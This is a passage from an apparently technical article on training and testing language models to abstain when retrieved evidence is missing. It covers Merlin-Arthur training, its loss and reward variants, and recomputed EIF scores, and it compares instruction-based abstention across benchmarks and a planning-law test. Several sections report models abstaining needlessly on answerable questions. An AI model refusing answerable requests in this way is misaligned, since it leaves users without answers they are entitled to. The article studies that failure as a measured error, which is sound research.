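The effect on a real model can be milder. Without the deadline clause, a model that has not memorised the answer cannot determine whether "too late" or "in time" is correct. If both are equally common in training, its best strategy is to give "Reject" 50% probability and each answer 25%. A system that outputs its most probable response will then abstain, but one that samples its responses will answer half the time. If the model has memorised the answer, "Reject" and that answer each get 50%.

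The averaged loss also weakens the incentive to check the evidence. If Morgana always removes the evidence, a quarter of the total weight falls on unsupported contexts. When "Reject" is the only target for those contexts, checking reduces the loss by *H*(1/4), or 0.81 bits per unit of weight. Under the averaged loss, "Reject" is the target for only one eighth of the total weight, and even a model that checks has a loss of at least 1 bit on Morgana's contexts. Checking therefore reduces the loss by only *H*(1/8) − 1/4, or 0.29 bits.

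Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues chose two targets because Morgana sometimes leaves evidence behind. They worried that training only for "Reject" would teach the model to abstain whenever someone had altered the context, which would raise soundness but lower completeness. The problem is real, but averaging over the two targets applies the same compromise to every stripped context, whether or not the evidence has survived.

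Parcalabescu describes a strict version in which abstention is the only target on Morgana's context. The loss is then smallest when the model always abstains there, and recalling a memorised answer no longer lowers it. But if any evidence for the answer survives in that context, the training label is wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that a few such labels would do little harm. Suppose evidence survives in 12.5% of Morgana's contexts, as in the earlier test example, and these contexts look the same as other supported ones. Then only 4% of the weight on supported contexts is on "Reject", so the model should still answer. The harm could be greater if the surviving evidence follows a recognisable pattern. Where the benchmark marks the evidence, the developer can check for any that survives and hide it before training.

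With the strict target, the weights also determine how cautious the model becomes. Suppose the model can't tell whether an altered context came from Merlin or Morgana, and let *m* be the probability that it came from Morgana. "Reject" becomes more probable than answering when

*m* > Merlin's weight / (Merlin's weight + Morgana's weight)

The threshold is two thirds with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, one half with equal weights, and one third with weights of 0.25 and 0.5. A developer who considers wrong answers worse than refusals should therefore give Morgana more weight.

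### Training with rewards

Parcalabescu also describes a version that uses reinforcement learning instead of reference outputs. Merlin and Morgana build the contexts as before, and the model produces several responses to each one. A correct answer earns a reward if the context is the original or Merlin's version, but only abstaining earns one if the context is Morgana's. This method needs neither human preference ratings nor a separate model to judge the responses.

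The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same context. Suppose the model responds eight times to the contract with its deadline clause removed. It abstains twice, says "in time" five times and says "too late" once. If an abstention earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the average is 0.25. The abstentions score 0.75 above the average, so training makes them more likely. The other responses, including the correct "too late", score 0.25 below it and become less likely.

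This method's main weakness is that it can reinforce abstaining only if the model already abstains sometimes. If all eight responses are answers, they all earn 0, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that context about abstaining. A model that abstains 1% of the time would produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight. The supervised loss avoids this problem because it raises the probability of "Reject" directly. A developer could therefore begin with supervised training and switch to rewards once the model abstains often enough.

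### The cost of generating masks

The altered contexts require no human labelling, but computing what to hide takes time at every step. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues report these times per training step on SQuAD, using code that they had not optimised:

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Added by sentence masks | Added by token masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 s | 3 s | 22 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 s | 6 s | 55 s |
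| Qwen3-4B | 13 s | 8 s | 68 s |

Sentence masks make each training step 50–62% longer, and token masks make it about five to six times as long. The researchers trained for 200 steps, which for Qwen3-4B takes 43 minutes with standard fine-tuning, 70 minutes with sentence masks and 4.5 hours with token masks, each on 64 GPUs.

These totals include the time to build the masks but not the extra time to train on three contexts instead of one. If that tripled the standard step time, the run with sentence masks would take about 2.6 hours.

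Long documents are a bigger problem, because AtMan's computation grows at least with the square of the length. A 200-sentence document needs at least 1,600 times as much computation as a five-sentence paragraph. If the 8 seconds for Qwen3-4B grew in proportion, building masks for 200 steps would take about a month. Treating each block of ten sentences as one unit would cut this to about three days.

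Building the masks in advance would save time for a developer comparing several settings, because every run could reuse them. It would not save time in a single run that uses each question only once, and the masks would no longer adapt to the model's current mistakes.

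## What unanswerable questions did to the bound in experiments

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues tested each model as its developer released it, after standard fine-tuning, and after Merlin-Arthur training. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. HotpotQA is the most informative of the three because it has no unanswerable questions. Standard fine-tuning on it therefore includes no examples of abstaining, and in Merlin-Arthur training only Morgana's contexts can teach the model to abstain.

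Every model received the same prompt in training and testing, including the instruction to abstain, so any difference between the three states comes from the training. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 200 steps with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they measured loose soundness.

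### HotpotQA, where every question has an answer

The table gives the January results for Llama-3.2-1B. Completeness and soundness come from conditional evaluation, and the last two rows give the effective error and the certified information calculated from them.

| | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full contexts | 51% | 80% | Similar to standard fine-tuning |
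| Completeness | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Soundness | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| Reported EIF | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Effective error, recomputed | 48% | 45% | 20% |
| EIF, recomputed | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Standard fine-tuning made the model much better at the benchmark but left the bound at zero. With the evidence hidden, the model gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions it had answered correctly from the full context. Merlin-Arthur training cut that to 10%, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the increase in the bound.

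However, completeness ended 8 percentage points lower after Merlin-Arthur training than after standard fine-tuning. This loss matters more than it seems to because the bound is sensitive to small errors once soundness is high. A model with 98% completeness and 90% soundness would have 0.49 bits of certified information instead of 0.28. A developer at this point would gain more from recovering the lost completeness than from raising soundness by a few points.

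Counts per 100 test questions are easier to compare because conditional evaluation used a different set of questions in each state. The last column assumes that accuracy after Merlin-Arthur training was also 80%.

| Out of 100 HotpotQA questions | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the full context | 51 | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, still correct on Merlin's version | 47 | 78 | 72 |
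| Of these, wrong on Morgana's version | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues write that Merlin-Arthur training increases completeness, although the conditional figure fell from 93% to 90%. The counts are consistent with both results: completeness over all questions rose because the trained model could answer many more of them.

### Did fine-tuning really erode soundness?

The fall in soundness from 35% to 26% could be due entirely to a change in which questions were counted, even though it resembles the erosion of abstention in the toy model. Suppose that the 80 questions the model answered correctly after fine-tuning included all 51 it had answered correctly before, and that its behaviour on the stripped versions of those 51 did not change. It would still give 33 wrong answers on them. The other 26 wrong answers would be on stripped versions of the 29 newly answered questions,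 a soundness of about 10%. That is low but possible, since questions a model has only just learned to answer are probably harder. Standard fine-tuning therefore did not teach the model to abstain, but it may not have made the model worse at abstaining.

The gain from Merlin-Arthur training is too large to explain this way. Even if all 8 wrong answers fell among the original 51 questions, soundness on those questions would be 84%, compared with 35% before training.

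### How much evidence Morgana left behind

A more serious doubt is that the trained and untrained models faced different stripped contexts, because Morgana chooses what to hide by running the model under test. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues report in the December 2025 version of the paper that Morgana reliably hid the gold evidence before training. After Merlin-Arthur training, the share of contexts in which the evidence survived stayed roughly constant as Morgana hid more text, and with token masking it could rise. The researchers write that Morgana's choices can "degenerate into uninformed guesses".

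They take this as a sign of robustness, and it partly is, because Morgana could no longer find a sentence whose removal produced a wrong answer. But it also makes the test easier. Suppose, for example, that the evidence survived in 40 of 100 stripped contexts, that the model answered all 40 correctly by reading it, and that it gave 10 wrong answers on the other 60. Measured soundness would be 90%, but it would be only 83% on the 60 contexts that lacked the evidence. Using the lower figure would reduce the bound from 0.28 to 0.18 bits.

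Another observation suggests that the models did learn to abstain. After Merlin-Arthur training on SQuAD 2.0, hiding the entire context no longer raised the probability of the correct answer. Morgana's weakness cannot explain this difference, because an empty context contains no evidence. However, abstaining on an empty context is much easier than noticing that a single clause is missing.

The researchers also used AtMan to examine which sentences influenced the 1B model's answers. On a multiple-choice version of a HotpotQA question that depends on two sentences, neither sentence influenced the model's answer before training, one did after standard fine-tuning, and both did after Merlin-Arthur training.

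On one unanswerable SQuAD question, the untrained model correctly chose "Reject", but partly because of two wrong options, "Denmark, Iceland and Norway" and "Rollo". Hiding either one made rejection less likely, although hiding a tempting wrong answer should make it more likely. Standard fine-tuning corrected this for one of the two options, and Merlin-Arthur training corrected it for both. These are single examples that the researchers selected, so they illustrate the intended effect but don't show how common it is. They do show that a model can abstain correctly for a bad reason, which a soundness rate does not measure.

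### SQuAD 2.0 and its ready-made abstentions

On SQuAD 2.0, standard fine-tuning alone reached an EIF of 0.34 to 0.45, depending on the model, which is higher than Merlin-Arthur training achieved with Llama-3.2-1B on HotpotQA. A third of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions are unanswerable, so standard fine-tuning on this benchmark already trains models to abstain. The higher EIF therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on answerable questions alone would teach abstention.

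Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that HotpotQA, where standard fine-tuning produced particularly low soundness, provides no explicit training signal for abstention, unlike SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA. This explanation fits the loss argument, but comparing the benchmarks cannot establish it, because they also differ in other ways.

One difference is that a single sentence is often enough to answer a SQuAD question, whereas a HotpotQA question depends on several facts. If Morgana hides one of those facts, the others can lead the model to a plausible wrong answer. This could make the same model less sound on HotpotQA, even with identical training.

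Unanswerable questions in the test set can also raise the measured score without any change in how the model handles missing evidence. A model that recognises that a question is unanswerable will usually pass on every version of its context.

Suppose that a model answers 100 test questions correctly, half of them answerable and half unanswerable. On the answerable half, it has the 98% completeness and 26% soundness of the fine-tuned HotpotQA model. On the unanswerable half, it always abstains. The results are as follows:

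| | Completeness | Soundness | Certified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 98% | 26% | 0.01 bits |
| Unanswerable questions | 100% | 100% | Not meaningful alone |
| All questions together | 99% | 63% | 0.14 bits |

The combined figures give a bound of 0.14 bits, although the model still answers wrongly in three quarters of the cases where Morgana removes the evidence.

### Removing the unanswerable questions

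A better test keeps the benchmark the same but removes the unanswerable questions. Parcalabescu reports such a test in her article on a later round of experiments with strict soundness. Without the unanswerable questions, the soundness of the model with standard fine-tuning fell to around a third. Merlin-Arthur training raised soundness and kept the grounding score (her name for the EIF under conditional evaluation) well above zero.

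With a soundness of one third and a completeness of 98%, the bound would be about 0.02 bits, which certifies almost nothing. As the loss argument predicts, the baseline's earlier score thus depended on the unanswerable questions and not on its general reading skill. The result also weakens the objection that HotpotQA is just a harder benchmark, because soundness was similarly low on another benchmark after its unanswerable questions were removed.

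How much this test shows depends on whether the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the test set, or both. Parcalabescu compares the situation to a company archive in which nobody has marked the unanswerable questions, which suggests that the researchers removed them from the training data. If they removed them only there, the fall in soundness is an effect of training. If they also removed them from the test set, some of the fall is a change in measurement, because the easy abstentions no longer raise the average. In the table above, removing the unanswerable half would lower soundness from 63% to 26% without changing the model. Her article does not make clear where the researchers removed the questions.

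Li and colleagues kept the test set fixed, so their experiment avoids this ambiguity and is the stronger evidence that abstention examples cause the improvement. Parcalabescu's test also shows that Morgana can supply those examples when the dataset has none.

### Recomputing the scores

The January paper gives enough figures to recompute its EIFs from its own formula. For Llama-3.2-1B on HotpotQA, the recomputed values are close to the reported ones, although the value after Merlin-Arthur training is 0.28 rather than the reported 0.31. Rounding explains only part of that gap, since errors of 9.5% each would still give 0.30.

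The reported EIFs match the error rates less closely on the other two benchmarks. On TriviaQA, 99% completeness and 91% soundness imply an EIF of about 0.55, but Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues report 0.03 and 0.29 for Llama-3.2-1B. They also report EIFs of zero on SQuAD 2.0 before training, although the error rates imply a positive bound. Llama-3.2-1B had 98% completeness there, so its EIF would round to zero only if soundness were 24% or lower.

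They do not explain these differences. The formula is probably not the cause, because they apply it correctly in their worked examples. For instance, they calculate that 85% completeness and 85% soundness certify 0.12 bits.

One possible explanation is that the table of results gives average error rates, while the EIF uses the error rate in the worse class, as the paper's formal definitions do. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the same theory to classifiers that see only a few selected concepts, likewise separates overall completeness and soundness from the errors for each class. If the classes in the experiments were answerable and unanswerable questions, the average rates of the model in the table above would imply 0.14 bits, but its EIF would be 0.01.

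The conjecture fits the pattern across benchmarks. HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions, so the average and the maximum would be the same there, and it is the benchmark where the recomputed values roughly match. The TriviaQA figures are also possible under the conjecture. If the completeness error was 1% in both classes, an EIF of 0.03 would require a soundness error of about 63% in the worse class. For the average to be only 9%, that class could make up at most a seventh of the questions the model answered correctly. An EIF of 0.29 would require a soundness error of about 22% in the worse class, which could then make up at most two fifths of those questions.

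Class-wise errors cannot explain every mismatch, however. The maximum of two rates is never lower than their average, so using the maximum cannot raise the EIF. Yet the reported EIF is higher than the recomputed one in three cases: Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on SQuAD 2.0 after standard fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA after Merlin-Arthur training. The range of 0.34 to 0.45 for standard fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 may therefore be somewhat too high.

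Averaging over batches could produce errors in this direction. The paper's training curves show the EIF at each step, and the mean of the EIFs from separate batches is usually higher than the EIF calculated from the pooled errors. For example, if both errors are 5% in one batch and 15% in another, the two EIFs are 0.53 and 0.12, and their mean is 0.33. Pooling gives errors of 10% each and an EIF of 0.28. Averaging would also explain the small excess on HotpotQA, but nothing in the paper confirms that the researchers calculated the reported values this way.

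The main HotpotQA result does not depend on which calculation is right, since both give an EIF near zero after standard fine-tuning and about 0.3 after Merlin-Arthur training. For SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA, the completeness and soundness rates are safer to compare than the reported EIFs. On TriviaQA, the gap between the reported and recomputed EIFs is as large as any training effect they might show.

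### The revised experiments

Parcalabescu's article describes more experiments than the January paper. It adds two benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, which is eight times the size of the largest earlier model. It also mentions tests from August 2026, so it is at least seven months newer than the January version. The table lists the article's results beside those of the two preprints.

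| | December 2025 preprint | January 2026 preprint, Llama-3.2-1B on HotpotQA | Parcalabescu's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of soundness | Loose | Loose | Strict |
| Fall in wrong answers without evidence, compared with the untrained model | 40–70 points | 55 points | Up to 35 points |
| The same, compared with standard fine-tuning | 10–25 points | 64 points | 18–20 points |
| EIF after Merlin-Arthur training | About 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.55–0.6 in five of six settings |

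These columns describe different experiments, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. For example, the training loss gave equal weight to the original context, Merlin's version and Morgana's version in the December preprint, but gave Merlin's version twice the weight of each of the others in the January preprint.

The new definition of soundness cannot explain the higher scores in the article, because it can only lower the EIF on the same outputs. A score of 0.55 to 0.6 corresponds to an effective error of 8–9%, compared with 20% in the January result. If completeness were 97%, for example, strict soundness would have to be about 93–95% to reach these scores.

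Something else must have improved, and the training loss is a likely candidate. Parcalabescu describes the strict version, in which abstention is the only target on Morgana's contexts, instead of the averaged loss used in January. Her simpler rule for ranking sentences may also have helped. Parcalabescu does not test either explanation directly by comparing the old and new versions with everything else unchanged.

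On HotpotQA in January, Merlin-Arthur training reduced wrong answers by 64 percentage points compared with standard fine-tuning. In the revised experiments, the reduction is 18 to 20 points "across five QA benchmarks", which include HotpotQA. If each benchmark falls within that range, the baseline must have become much sounder. If the range describes averages over the benchmarks, the gap on HotpotQA could still be large and the gaps on the others small.

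The same question applies to the grounding scores. Parcalabescu reports that they rose by up to 0.38, so in the five settings where the final score was at least 0.55, the starting score must have been at least 0.17, whichever baseline she means. With 98% completeness, a score of 0.17 requires a soundness of about 69%. In January, the HotpotQA baseline had a soundness of 26% and an EIF of zero. Either standard fine-tuning did far better on HotpotQA in the new experiments, or HotpotQA was the one setting that did not reach 0.55.

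According to the article, accuracy on answerable questions matched that of standard fine-tuning, so the gains did not come from refusing more questions of every kind. Parcalabescu also writes that only Merlin-Arthur training reduced both error rates. That was not true of the conditional rates for Llama-3.2-1B in January, where completeness error rose from 7% to 10%.

Both rounds support the conclusion that models trained with Merlin and Morgana give fewer wrong answers when the evidence is missing, and the later round supports it under stricter scoring too. The size of the advantage over standard fine-tuning differed between rounds, and it probably depends heavily on how many unanswerable questions the ordinary training data already contains.

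### Training the retriever on the same contexts

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues also used the altered contexts to train the retriever, which could reduce how often the generator needs to abstain. A retriever learns from positive documents, which it should rank high for a given question, and negative ones, which it should rank low. If the trained generator answered correctly from Merlin's version of a document, the researchers added that version to the positives. If it answered incorrectly or abstained on Morgana's version, they added that version to the negatives.

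In the December version, this ranked the correct document first more often than ordinary retriever training did, by 3 to 8 percentage points. In a further comparison on SQuAD 2.0, using both Merlin's and Morgana's contexts worked better than using Morgana's alone.

The size of the gain may not carry over to a working system. Pre-trained retrievers did so well on these benchmarks that improvements were hard to see, so the researchers weakened theirs by keeping only the first ten layers and resetting the weights of those layers. Developers reproducing the method should follow the description in the text, not the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode adds Morgana's context only if the generator's output is both unsound and an abstention, but it counts every abstention as sound, so the condition can never hold.

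Better retrieval cannot replace abstention, as one measurement from these experiments shows. The researchers took documents that answered a question, removed the sentence containing the answer, and compared how closely the pre-trained retriever matched each version to the question. The version without the answer scored almost as high as the original, and higher than other passages from the same source. A retriever that ranks by similarity can therefore return the right contract without the ten-day clause and score it almost as high as the complete one.

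## Whether an instruction to abstain is enough

A developer who worries about missing clauses can add a line to the prompt that tells the model to abstain when the context does not settle the question. This takes little effort, and some evidence suggests that it works. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on 100 questions with no context at all. The models answered every question when the prompt did not tell them to abstain. When it did, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. If any capable model can follow the instruction, special training would seem unnecessary.

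However, an empty context is the easiest case, and a failed retrieval usually still returns several relevant passages.

### Prompts tested in four kinds of context

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models without fine-tuning them: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 1,000 questions came equally from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question had five passages, in up to four versions:

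- The supportive context contains only passages with the evidence, repeated to fill the five places.
- The degraded context replaces two of the five with distractors, which the retriever ranked highly but which do not contain the answer.
- The missing context contains five distractors.
- The misleading context contains four distractors and one evidence passage in which a program has replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

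The program could build a clean misleading version for only 532 questions, which were easier than the rest.

The simplest prompt instructed the model to answer from the context alone. The second added an instruction to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and the third also instructed the model to reason first about whether it did. Two other methods used the second prompt, then had the model answer again from memory, without the documents. If the model was reasonably confident in this second answer, one method compared it with the first, and the other used a separate model to look for passages that contradicted it. Both methods abstained if they found a conflict.

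The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two benchmarks. The last two columns cover only the 532 questions with a misleading version.

| Method | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Instruction and reasoning | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0% | 37.8% |
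| Comparison with remembered answer | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Search for contradicting passages | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

When the evidence was missing, no model instructed to abstain answered more than 1% of the questions on either benchmark. Even the simplest prompt did well, partly because its required output format already offered a choice between "answer" and "abstain". By contrast, the untrained Qwen3-8B in Li and colleagues' experiment had no instruction to abstain and answered every unsupported question.

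On supportive contexts, the instruction also turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of those answers, 46% had been correct, so the models lost roughly one in nine of the correct answers they had given before.

This test also covers only complete retrieval failure, because the missing contexts contain none of the evidence passages. The contract case is harder because a relevant clause remains. Deiseroth and colleagues kept part of each document visible in their tests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a soundness of only 35% on HotpotQA, despite a similar instruction. That model is much smaller than Setiawan's, so the partial evidence may not explain the whole difference in results.

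### Noticing false evidence is a different task

With the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the Natural Questions items when the evidence was missing and 74.3% of them when it was misleading. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, the edited passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Across the three models, 63% of the answers given under this instruction repeated the planted error.

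Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure, which is too harsh as a measure of grounding. The edited passage supports "Anne Archer", so a model that gives this name has followed the prompt's instruction to answer from the context alone, and its answer is grounded even though it is false. The 41.6% in the table is therefore not a soundness error in the sense used for missing evidence. Merlin-Arthur training would probably not reduce it, because Morgana hides evidence but never falsifies it.

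A model can sometimes notice a false passage because it fits badly with the question or the other passages. Under the plain instruction, the models answered about 63% of the misleading Natural Questions items but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a HotpotQA question often breaks its connection to the other facts.

When the false passage fits well, the system needs another source to compare it with. The two memory checks reduced answers to misleading contexts to about 14%, but they also discarded many correct answers. Of the correct answers that the models had given from supportive contexts under the plain instruction, the comparison of answers discarded half and the search for contradictions discarded 31%. Neither check would help much with a private archive, which the model cannot remember. Similarly, Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA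 questions when it had no documents, so the comparison rarely applied and reduced its answers to misleading contexts only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

### A test on German planning files

Parcalabescu describes a test by Aleph Alpha, the German company that developed Merlin-Arthur training for language models. The test uses real documents from the approval procedure for a hydrogen pipeline near Lingen. In each of the 100 items, the model gets one condition of a legal rule and has to say whether the project meets it. The context is usually 20,000 to 30,000 characters of applications, environmental reports and compensation plans.

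The researchers gave every system the same instruction to answer "True", "False" or "Reject", and to use "Reject" when the information was insufficient or the system was in doubt. They also asked each system to try to keep its reasoning within 3,000 tokens. On 12 August 2026, they ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 with reasoning effort set to high. They compared these with two versions of an internal 30-billion-parameter model, one trained with the Merlin-Arthur method and one trained on the same data without it. The Merlin-Arthur version was trained with reinforcement learning, but not on this legal task. Each system answered each item once.

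The file does not settle 22 of the 100 items. The table shows how many of these 22 each system correctly rejected, and how many wrong verdicts (incorrect "True" or "False" answers) it gave across all 100. Parcalabescu gives exact totals for two systems, and the minimums for the others follow from her remaining figures.

| System | Correctly rejected, out of 22 | Strict soundness | Wrong verdicts, out of 100 |
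|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model, Merlin-Arthur training | 20 | 91% | 5 |
| Internal model, standard training | 11 | 50% | At least 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 73% | At least 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 73% | At least 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 73% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 27% | At least 16 |

On the 78 items that the file settles, the Merlin-Arthur model gave 3 of its 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 9 of its 15. Yet Parcalabescu calls Opus 4.8 the most accurate system overall. For that to be true, the Merlin-Arthur model must have needlessly rejected at least ten more of the settled items than Opus 4.8 did, so its completeness was at most 83%. Compared with Opus 4.8, a user would get ten fewer wrong verdicts but at least ten more needless rejections. That may well be a good trade in planning law, where a wrong verdict can be costly.

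### The nature-protection exemption

One of the 22 items is whether the project can be exempted from certain nature-protection bans. The rule allows an exemption only if the developer has applied for one and it is necessary, either for an overriding public interest or to avoid the unreasonable hardship that enforcing the ban would cause.

The file contains an application for an exemption in a landscape-protection area and a promise of further applications if necessary. It contains nothing about hardship. It includes a statement that the German legislature sees an overriding public interest in building hydrogen pipelines quickly, but that statement appears in support of a different request. Nothing in the file establishes that this exemption is necessary, so the reference answer is "Reject".

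Only the Merlin-Arthur model and Opus 4.8 gave that answer. The internal model with standard training treated the statement about hydrogen pipelines as the public interest that the rule requires. Opus 5 combined the same statement with the exemption request and answered "True". GPT-5.5 also answered "True" after 2,035 reasoning tokens, and GPT-5.6 did so after 166. Answering from the written-form clause in the contract case is the same kind of mistake.

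The two correct verdicts came with weaker explanations. The Merlin-Arthur model said that the file does not mention an application for an exemption, although the reference analysis finds one for the landscape-protection area. Opus 4.8 noted that further applications would follow only if needed and that the project avoids affecting protected biotopes. As Parcalabescu summarises them, neither explanation identifies the main problem, that the public-interest argument supports another request.

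The reference answer also involves a legal judgement. A lawyer could argue that the legislature's view of hydrogen pipelines covers this one and, together with the exemption request, is enough. With only 22 unsettled items, a few disputed labels could change the ranking.

### What a sample of 22 can settle

Every system answered the same items, so two systems can be compared by counting the items on which only one of them succeeded. The Merlin-Arthur model correctly rejected four more items than each of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if only the Merlin-Arthur model succeeded on four items and only the other system succeeded on none. Even then, if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The test therefore provides little evidence that the 30-billion-parameter model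 is better than these three at recognising unsettled questions.

The difference between the two internal models is more convincing. If training made no difference, a gap of 20 to 11 would arise by chance at most about 2% of the time, however much the two models' successes overlapped. The two also shared a base model, training data and prompt, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the method.

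But it still compares one training run with another. Parcalabescu does not specify whether the standard version also used reinforcement learning. If it used supervised training, some of the gap could come from that difference. The test also does not include the internal model before either kind of training. Without that result, we can't tell how much the instruction achieved by itself, or whether standard training made the model less willing to reject.

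All 100 items also come from one project's files, and the company tested its own method. It published the inputs and outputs, so other researchers can check the scoring and labels. Parcalabescu describes the evaluation as small and early.

### Independent tests of the instruction

Larger independent tests also suggest that instructing a model to abstain is often not enough when the documents are relevant but incomplete. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark built from real business queries. In the 227 cases where the documents were on topic but insufficient, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, refused to answer only 42.7% of the questions, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6%.

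Some of these prompts contained explicit rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence, and Miao and colleagues compared the cases with and without them. In the cases with rules, all 13 models were significantly better at recognizing conflicting passages, but only two refused significantly more often when the documents were insufficient. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

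This looks like the reverse of Setiawan's result, where an instruction worked well when evidence was missing and badly when it was misleading. The tasks differed, though. A conflict between two passages is visible in the context, but nothing contradicted Setiawan's misleading passage. Setiawan's models also had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, while the business prompts combined any rule about refusal with several other requirements for content and format.

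A more cautiously worded instruction can replace one error with another. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) studied questions about whether something is absent from a record, such as whether a contract contains any deadline for reporting defects. A model that finds no deadline can answer "no" if it has the complete contract, but should answer "unknown" if it has only a few retrieved clauses.

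The first prompt stated this rule, and the second added an instruction to choose "unknown" when uncertain. For Qwen3.5-9B, the added instruction cut unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates changed by only one or two points in each direction. Gemma-4-12B improved more clearly, as its unjustified "no" answers fell from 45% to 31% while its needless "unknown" answers rose only from 5% to 7%.

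Earlier turns in the conversation also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) kept the evidence the same and varied how an earlier turn presented a claim. With neutral evidence, a confident statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 32 percentage points. A user's insistence on the claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41 points. This increase may partly reflect the request to confirm the claim, since the scoring counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it could not confirm the claim.

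### Whether newer models abstain more

In the planning-law test, Opus 5 correctly rejected ten fewer items than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one prompt and one set of files. Neither *EnterpriseRAG* nor the broader benchmark below includes either model, so their results cannot confirm the drop.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the Minecraft wiki from March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned features that appeared in the wiki only after that date. One question is how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper. Models could also answer from memory, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises that neither the wiki copy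 nor its memory contains the answer.

They found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly abstained. Comparisons within model families went in different directions:

| Older model | Correct abstentions | Newer model | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | GPT-5 mini | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.0% | GPT-5 nano | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3% | Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% |
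| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 73.7% | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.3% | Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% |

The differences of one or two points are within the margin of error. The Gemma and Qwen figures are for models with their optional reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the rate fell to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B and to 15.6% for Qwen3.5 27B, but it rose for several older Qwen3 models.

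Some of the low scores depend on what counts as abstaining. Qwen3 32B, for example, replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues do not count this as abstention, because an old copy of the wiki cannot show that an item does not exist now. They report that their finding on release dates changes if such replies count as abstentions. Their stricter rule makes sense for a system that answers from an archive. A model makes the same mistake when it concludes that a contract has no deadline because the few clauses it retrieved do not mention one.

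A single retrieval of documents raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, whereas the models tested by Joren and colleagues abstained less when they received documents. The difference may arise because a list of the other types of armour makes the missing one easier to notice. When the models could request further searches, however, the rate fell to 46.4%, while the accuracy score on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) describes a similar failure in GPT-5.4, which searched for evidence, found enough to show that the question rested on a false premise, and answered anyway.

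Models also differ in how often they abstain needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who switches models but keeps the same prompt may therefore change both error rates.

Better question answering does not bring better abstention either. In the Minecraft test, larger open-weight models scored higher on answerable questions but did not correctly abstain more often. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy of any system under single retrieval (77.2%), but it failed to abstain on almost two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

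## How abstention training goes wrong and how to notice it

When an instruction is not enough, a developer can train the model to abstain, but this training can fail in ways that an ordinary test does not show. Test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions, so a shortcut the model learned in training can work on the test too.

### Unanswerable examples that are too easy

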